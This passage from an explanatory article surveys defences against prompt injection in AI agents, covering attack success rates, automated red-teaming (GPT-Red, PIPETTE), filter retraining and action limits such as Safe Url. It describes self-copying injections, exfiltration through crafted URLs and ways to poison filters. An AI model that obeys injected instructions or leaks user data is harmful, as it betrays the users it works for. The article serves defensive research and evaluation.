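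It is less certain how well this resistance carries over to other attackers. TechRepublic reported that in OpenAI's own tests from August, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Luna did slightly better than the other two in these tests, but it did worst on the newer Gray Swan benchmark and on the replayed GitHub attacks. The tests used different scenarios and settings, which could explain the reversal. Or Luna may have learned to resist OpenAI's test attacks better than attacks in general.

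OpenAI's October score for GPT-6 Sol implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, which would be a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol if the tests were the same. OpenAI also reports that new training methods made GPT-6 Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks. This does not show that Astra resists injections better, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user.

An automated attacker can also reveal types of attack that nobody has seen in live use. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes injections that make an agent copy them into its own emails or files, where another agent might read them. OpenAI found them in June 2026 and disclosed them in September. All of the examples were simulated and showed one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents passing it on. OpenAI has made self-copying one of GPT-Red's training goals, so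 that future models can learn to resist it.

Models trained against GPT-Red could remain vulnerable to the kinds of attacks it is weaker at producing. These include attacks that span several messages or appear in images, and OpenAI plans to keep using human testers for them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026).

### More attacks, but the same trick

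A larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence if most of them use the same trick. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment from the *PIPETTE* study that compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each attacked the same small model on 560 tasks, and the researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks. They tested both copies with three attack methods that neither had been trained on, using 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak.

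| Attacker used for training | Successful attacks collected | Tasks broken by the best new method |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |

With only 40 tasks, a difference of eight could be chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three setups. The researchers think both attackers kept reusing a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. The attackers had checks for variety, but these measured differences in wording, so an attacker could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

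The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. One of the trained models also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training, so it had not become safer by refusing to work.

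### Retraining the filter

Developers can also improve the filters around a model, which doesn't risk changing the model's other abilities. In late 2025, Anthropic trained the models behind its Chrome extension with reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contained injections, and it also improved the filters that scan untrusted content. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

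| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut the attack success rate by about four fifths for every model. The differences between models were smaller than this effect. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 was no more resistant than Sonnet 4, while attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 42% less often than on either Sonnet model.

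An attacker who studied the new filters might do better than the automated attacker in this test, as happened with the filters Nasr and colleagues tested. Anthropic considers a success rate of about 1% a meaningful risk.

### What ordinary attacks can teach

Training on the attacks that agents meet in ordinary use is a poor way to teach a model to resist a skilled attacker. Most of the attacks in the web crawl were copies of a few templates that told the model to abandon its task. A model could learn to ignore that instruction without learning that web pages have no authority to instruct it. OpenAI warns that collections of human red-team attacks and attacks from live use are small, and that models quickly overfit to them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

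Reinforcement learning also needs attacks that sometimes work. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt the same task several times, then reinforces the attempts that scored above average. GPT-5.5 followed the original injections in only 0.49% of the tasks that Chen and colleagues tested. If it attempted each task eight times, it would resist the injection every time in at least 96% of tasks, so comparing those attempts would teach it nothing about resistance.

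Ordinary attacks are more useful for filters, which also need to stop common and crude text. Pages from live use also show where people place injections and what harmless instructions look like. A developer can use the harmless instructions to teach a model not to stop work whenever a page mentions AI. An automated red team can also start from live attacks, keeping the attacker's goal but changing the method.

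Training on live traffic would also give attackers a way to influence the training. For example, a dishonest seller could plant hundreds of crude injections that mention a competitor's vacuum cleaner. A filter trained on them might treat the competitor's name as a sign of an attack and block honest reviews. An attacker could also repeat a phrase in harmless text until the filter classified it as safe, then use the phrase in an injection.

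Google's Workspace process offers some protection, because staff reproduce each attack before they add it to the catalogue. Imitating an attacker's technique, as OpenAI describes, is also safer than training directly on the attacker's text. A developer who trains on such text can limit the number of examples from any one site and test the new filter on ordinary pages before releasing it.

### Limiting what the agent may do

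Developers can also accept that some injections will deceive the model and limit what those injections can achieve. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this approach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be 'solved' for browser agents*. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer trains them to recognise liars but also limits how much they can refund, because some liars will succeed.

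OpenAI's Safe Url, one design of this kind, is meant to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. For example, an injected page might persuade the agent to open a web address that ends with the user's passport number, which would send the number to the attacker's server even if the page that loaded were blank. When Safe Url detects such a transfer, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies it to pages that the agent opens in Atlas and to searches in its research tool. Safe Url is a second line of defence, since the model has already refused in most cases the company knows of.

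This protection can interrupt legitimate tasks, because agents often need to share information. An agent that books a flight has to give the airline a passport number, and the user may have to approve it. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation in 5,000 tasks a month, and ten of those tasks involve an attack. Only one request in 500 then involves an attack, and users who have approved many harmless requests may approve that one too.

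Stricter limits make an agent less useful. OpenAI advises people to use Atlas without logging in to websites when a task doesn't require it. That keeps an attacker away from the user's accounts, but the agent can't read the user's email or check an order. Google DeepMind found that a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information cut the success rate of the strongest calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning could also stop the agent from sharing information the user wants shared, and Shi, Lin and colleagues suspect that it would work less well against more complex attacks.

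A limit also protects only against the actions it covers. Safe Url addresses information theft, so an agent that can delete files needs a separate safeguard, such as a backup or a mandatory confirmation. None of these measures would prevent a biased recommendation.
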